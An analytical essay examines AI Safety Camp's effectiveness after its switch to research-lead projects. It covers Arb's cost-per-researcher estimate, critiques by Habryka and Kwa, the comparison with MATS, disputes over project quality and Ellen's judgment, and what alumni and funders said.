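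Arb also surveyed alumni and received 24 responses. Four respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already heading. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. If the camp made no difference to anyone who did not reply, the four are only 1.6% of the 249 people Arb used as the total.

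Arb settled on a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence, and applied it to a camp of 100 people costing either $60,000 or $300,000:

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | Cost per researcher, $60,000 camp | Cost per researcher, $300,000 camp |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |

The $12,000 and $30,000 in the headline are the two middle values in Arb's full range of $6,000 to $60,000. At the 1.6% rate, the cost would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000. For comparison, Arb calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that had supported early camps, paid an average of $53,000 a year for people to build their AI safety skills.

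The weakest part of the estimate is the claim that the camp caused the career changes. Anyone who applies to AI Safety Camp is already interested in the subject, and some of the eight might have published without the camp. Arb had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants, and did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work.

The estimate is even less informative about the research-lead format. All the participants whose publications Arb tracked had attended before the change. The survey total is large enough to include people from AISC8, but 24 responses across that many editions are too few to measure any one of them. The two camp budgets, however, are close to the $58,000 and $313,000 that the organizers had proposed for future editions. The headline figure therefore seems to combine results from the older formats with the costs of the new one.

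This could make the new format look better or worse than it is. AISC9 had well over 100 participants, which would lower the cost per researcher if the same share changed careers. But it accepted a much larger share of its applicants, and most participants had less experienced leaders, so a smaller share might have changed careers.

Linsefors wrote in a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that Arb would publish a second report, with interviews with the camp's most successful alumni about how much it had mattered to them. That report does not seem to have appeared, and the organizers' appeals for AISC11 and AISC12 do not mention it. A comment under the first report suggested repeating the analysis for AISC8 alone, because its many participants had all gone through the same format. They have now had more than three years to publish, but no such analysis appears to exist.

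## The dispute over project quality

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, assessed AISC8 for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). He recommended against a grant, and the fund rejected the application. He explained why in a January 2024 comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The organizers seemed to want to build the camp around research leads, so he had mostly judged the leads and their teams. Almost none of the leads or their research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

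Habryka still felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier camps. But AISC8's research leads looked much weaker to him than those of past years, so he would not predict its results from the earlier camps' record. The new format let funders judge a camp by its leads. At AISC1 to AISC5, teams settled on projects only after the organizers had accepted the participants, so a funder had little to go on except the camp's record.

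Habryka's comparison with past years is harder to follow. Before AISC8, only AISC6 and AISC7 had put people in charge of topics before teams formed. Those at AISC6 were established researchers, and the leads from almost any open call would look weak by comparison. Yet he said his expectations had fallen for camps after 2021, which would include AISC6. In his comment, he did not name the leads he doubted or explain what was wrong with their plans, so others cannot check his assessment against the teams' later work.

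In December 2023, AI Safety Camp told donors that one person had evaluated the camp for both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the previous round. The organizers' reply to Habryka's comment indicates that he was this evaluator. The camp said he was too busy to evaluate it again, and that he guessed he was not very interested in most of the AISC9 projects or in the new stream on restricting AI.

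### Kwa's critique and the comparison with MATS

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, did not know why funders had turned the camp down, but thought there was a more than 30% chance that they had a good reason. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Kwa wrote that colleagues remembered the camp as good, but that this was no reason to think it was still good. MATS, a selective full-time program that pairs promising newcomers with well-known safety researchers, had improved for two years and become more prestigious. Some people also went straight to residencies at AI companies. Kwa therefore expected the camp to miss out on the best applicants.

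Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but replied that MATS could not grow enough to replace the camp because it draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known people. She wrote that after MATS has made its choices, dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring remain. She argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe that only top talent matters and that these programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected that the first belief was wrong and thought the second was "kind of insane". Some of the camp's participants had later got into MATS, which she took as proof that the camp helps people whom MATS does not yet recognize.

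Those participants might have got into MATS anyway, although another commenter noted that MATS asks applicants about previous research experience. A funder's choice is also harder than Linsefors describes, because MATS could reject many good people and still be the better place for the next grant.

The comparison with MATS depends partly on cost. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in AISC6, found the camp less valuable than MATS but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which she put at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed at $50,000 for MATS. By her figures, MATS costs 17 to 83 times as much. Even if every MATS participant became a researcher because of the program, each new researcher would cost $50,000, more than the $12,000 to $30,000 in Arb's headline estimate for the camp. So unless the camp's new format leads far fewer people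 to change careers than Arb assumed, the case for MATS depends on how good its researchers are.

Kwa thought Arb had left out quality. A few researchers produce most of the value in a field, so Kwa wanted someone to add up the research that recent alumni had gone on to do. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was unsure how many would have succeeded without it. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, thought the camp was so cheap that it was probably worth running even for someone 80% convinced that only top talent matters.

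### Papers, posts and a commissioned evaluation

Kwa also looked at the papers that the organizers listed on Manifund. Only two were published after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other in a NeurIPS workshop. Kwa considered this a poor rate for a program whose last edition had 52 participants. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in AISC6, replied that the list had only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had not fallen much. AISC8 had also ended only seven months earlier, which left little time to write a paper and get it through peer review. The list has grown slowly since then. Ellen's appeal for AISC11 added one paper from the new format, by Rosati's AISC9 team, and *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* mentions further published papers.

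The organizers did not accept papers as the main measure. Linsefors said most of the camp's value came from what participants learned, and the list left out everything alumni published later. Ellen said the camp did not push teams toward selective journals and conferences, and invited critics to read some of the roughly 50 outputs from past editions. But he thought it would be concerning if papers, grants and jobs became rarer relative to the camp's size.

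Kwa replied that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clear and good enough to be useful, and that conferences let newcomers meet experienced researchers. Submitting work to journals and conferences matters more now than at AISC6, because they could supply the expert criticism that the new format lacks.

Kwa did not have the time or expertise to judge posts on so many subjects, but compared one by Jeremy Gillen's AISC8 team with one of Kwa's own. Kwa's post had taken nine person-weeks and was, in Kwa's view, not quite good enough to publish. The team's post seemed to Kwa a little worse and had a little less content. Kwa estimated that it had taken four people working half-time for 12 weeks, or 24 person-weeks, plus some of Gillen's time.

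A team member called this a significant overestimate and guessed 12 to 15 person-weeks. This member had worked around ten hours a week and said the team were beginners who had spent a lot of time learning about the topic. The lower estimate fits AI Safety Camp's summary of the project, which lists five members besides Gillen. Five people working ten hours a week for 12 weeks would put in 15 full-time weeks. The team still spent a third to two-thirds more time than Kwa on a slightly weaker result, which seems respectable for beginners working part-time. But this comparison covers only one of the team's posts, and Kwa was judging it against his own.

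Kwa changed position on some points. Kwa edited the original critique to link to Linsefors's reply about learning, and wrote that she might be right about why the camp could manage without the most talented applicants. Someone, apparently Kwa, also told Bushnaq that his description of the camp's place in the training pipeline was "pretty reassuring". Bushnaq had continued his camp project at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and the same person accepted that the lack of a publication was not a bad sign, since the work was proprietary.

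Kwa's last complaint was that the organizers had commissioned Arb's evaluation themselves. Ellen called this a valid concern but said that Arb had given the job to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Holton and Yagudin said that Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp, and that the directors and the organizers had a chance to comment on the report before publication. Another commenter thought that evaluators rarely publish strong criticism of the people paying them, even when they will not work for those people again. Linsefors answered that she and Ellen had wanted an honest assessment, largely to test their own beliefs.

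She also pointed to two evaluations that the camp had not commissioned: a survey by Daniel Filan, in which the camp ranked first for average usefulness, and Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. Both date from 2022, before the first edition with research leads. Arb's career data also predate the change, so a more independent version of its study would have provided no more evidence about the new format.

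### How much to filter

Linsefors trusted participants to judge the published plans, but she reported that one participant, probably from AISC8, regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing something else. She took this seriously, but gave more weight to the alumni she regularly met who had found the camp useful. These alumni are a biased sample, since people who thought the camp was a waste of time are less likely to stay in the field and meet her.

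Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project on AI advisors, wanted the camp to filter projects more strictly. Commenting on Ellen's appeal for AISC11, Leong wrote that the camp expected too much of people new to the field, and that participants would get a better sense of what makes research useful if every project had to have a strong theory of change. Linsefors replied that the camp already required a theory of change that made sense. But her standard was lower than Leong's, because she would accept a project that relied on assumptions she found unlikely. A newcomer might take that acceptance as an endorsement.

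The organizers have since moved toward Leong's position. Kralisch turned down a larger share of proposals for AISC11 than Linsefors had for AISC9. In early 2026 Ellen said that checking research assumptions more rigorously would help participants develop "stronger research intuitions", which is close to Leong's argument.

Linsefors gave her fullest reply to Habryka in January 2025, also under the AISC11 appeal. She pointed out that his was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most other work in the field. The camp had always supported a broad range of work, so she guessed the new structure had led him to pay more attention to individual projects. She allowed that the format might also produce projects he found less exciting. Since the camp could grow, projects did not have to compete for places, and she expected people to disagree strongly about which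 ones were good. She thought many newcomers would learn more from even a weak project than they would alone. The organizers were strictest about projects that might do harm.

People did disagree about which projects were bad. Barnett read the AISC9 list and thought everything in Linsefors's stream was good or fine. He worried about three of the four projects in Ellen's stream, because careless advocacy could make people in AI safety look uninformed, and newcomers might not realize how unusual the views behind it were. Ellen worried about technical projects that treat making large AI models safe as simple, because companies could use such work to make dangerous systems look safe. This disagreement supports Linsefors's prediction, but it does not address the criticism from Habryka, who was unexcited by nearly everything he saw at AISC8. The organizers could test the prediction by having several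 outside reviewers rank the same proposals and later comparing the rankings with the results. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

A funder who likes only some of the projects might want to pay for those alone, as Habryka had considered. A commenter on AI Safety Camp's funding case for AISC11 suggested letting donors choose between technical research and advocacy, after hearing someone complain that the camp's scope was far too broad. The organizers replied that more than half their time went to communication and logistics for all the teams, that earmarking stipends would add paperwork, and that separate fundraising could cause conflict within the camp. They had been more flexible in December 2023, when they told donors they could earmark money for anything.

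### Ellen's role in choosing projects

In January 2025 Habryka gave a different main reason for not supporting the camp. He wrote that he no longer trusted Ellen's judgment and might otherwise have filled the funding gap himself. Many people close to the camp had told him that it had become worse because of her judgment, and he thought, without much confidence, that the record of the last few editions was negative.

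This objection is separate from the one about AISC8. Habryka's doubts about the research leads in 2023 applied to nearly the whole program, and a new organizer would not have resolved them. By 2025 he was apparently willing to consider funding the camp if someone else ran it, even though its projects would presumably still have come from an open call.

Kwa had raised a similar concern a year earlier. Ellen had shared Forrest Landry's writing arguing that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and some camp projects dealt directly with that argument. Kwa thought the writing was poor and doubted whether Ellen could tell good research from bad, but added that Ellen might still have contributed a lot to the camp's success. Ellen acknowledged that some of the pieces had not been ready to share.

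Linsefors replied to Habryka that she would not have rejected any project Ellen had accepted, and that Ellen's involvement in the other stream was only logistical. Her reply is less reassuring now, because Ellen's stream has since doubled in size and Linsefors is no longer an organizer.

In his replies to Barnett, Ellen explained how he made some of these choices. One of his AISC9 projects was about specifying the conditions an AI model is designed for, which even Barnett thought was fine. The others dealt with journalism on the misuse of AI, legal support for creative professionals, and possible ways to message Congress about AI's harms. Ellen said the last project would only assess such campaigns, not run one, but he still considered it borderline. He had several calls with its lead and accepted it on the condition that the lead recruit people with experience in policy communication, which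 the lead did. Barnett thought Ellen would probably be more careful in future, but was still fairly worried about advocacy done badly.

Bushnaq, who knew many people connected to the camp, had not heard that it was getting worse. He asked Habryka for details and said they might change his mind. He had argued with Ellen about Landry's claims during AISC6 and found them unconvincing, but still thought that edition was fantastic. However, AISC6 is limited evidence of Ellen's judgment about projects, because established mentors had chosen the problems.

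Habryka also said that concerns about Ellen had come up in at least three or four conversations about whether to join the camp. Linsefors doubted that this had a significant effect. Applications to join a team had just risen sharply, so any effect on the total was small compared with that increase, but the total does not show whether the most experienced people were staying away.

### Who had seen the new format

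Many former participants wrote in support of the camp during its appeals for money, but some of them knew only the older formats.

| Supporter | Role before the change | Role since the change |
|---|---|---|
| JJ Hepburn | AISC3 participant, helped organize AISC4 | none mentioned |
| Marius Hobbhahn | AISC6 participant | none mentioned |
| Lucius Bushnaq | AISC6 participant | donor |
| Karl von Wendt | AISC6 participant | led an AISC8 team |
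| Chris Leong | 2020 participant | led a project |
| Ariel Gil | none mentioned | AISC8 team member |
| Tristan Williams | none mentioned | led an AISC9 project |

Bushnaq gave €5,000 in the winter of 2023–24 because he thought he might never have become a safety researcher without AISC6. He had looked only briefly at the AISC9 projects, but they seemed no worse on average than those in AISC6. This surprised and impressed him because established mentors had not proposed them. His impression is the closest to a direct reply to Habryka from someone who knew the mentor-led format well. But Habryka was judging the leads for a different edition and had presumably looked more closely than Bushnaq.

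Hobbhahn supported the camp and found it hard to see how it could do more harm than good "unless something drastically changed since my cohort", though he said he had not researched the matter. The source of the projects had changed since his cohort. He already thought the camp's projects were of lower quality than those at MATS, but found this acceptable for an early educational program with more junior participants.

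Gil, who had seen the new format, thought that the bar for projects was not too low. In Gil's view, some projects were more promising than others, but the camp gave people a chance to try useful work, and a few successes could make up for the failures. Gil had been on one of the successful teams, which became AI Standards Lab. Williams was grateful that the organizers had judged the idea and not only Williams's experience, an openness that critics saw as a weakness.

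Von Wendt and Leong had experienced both formats. Von Wendt learned a great deal in both roles but did not say which format was better. Leong found leading a project even more valuable than participating in 2020, because the weekly meetings kept the work moving and the team came up with ideas that Leong would never have considered. Their accounts are good evidence that leads benefit, but they do not show that teammates learn as much as they would from an established mentor.

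Ellen thought AISC3 and AISC4 had been the weakest editions. He had been burned out during AISC3, and the pandemic had forced AISC4 online. Yet Hepburn credited AISC3 with bringing forward a full-time career in AI safety by at least 18 months.

Funders were also divided. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund called themselves "a big believer in this project" when the camp sought money for AISC10, but the fund did not make a main grant. Austin Chen of Manifund made a small donation to AISC11 and wondered whether other donors were holding back because the camp had become worse, as Habryka said, or because it was bad at raising money. Chen relied mostly on what others had written and also had doubts about the projects to stop or pause AI. Linsefors's departure was another concern, but she said she was tired of organizing and still thought the camp was great.

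The organizers' most prominent endorsement is from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing" and said it would be his first choice among programs that bring new people into the field. He rated his confidence in the recommendation "high," compared with "medium" for MATS. But he doubted that the field needed more such programs, and he based his praise on what others had told him. "Everyone says they are great," he wrote, though Habryka is an exception. The entry also repeats praise from his 2024 list and still names Linsefors as a leader, so it is probably not a new assessment of the camp in late 2025.

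Newer judgments contain little about the projects themselves. Bushnaq supported the camp again in late 2025, citing its "very good" track record. Ellen's Manifund page lists a single $40,000 donation for AISC12 from about January 2026, nearly as much as the whole AISC11 campaign had raised, but gives no reason for it. The LTFF will not reconsider its decision, because its managers have stepped back and are closing the fund.
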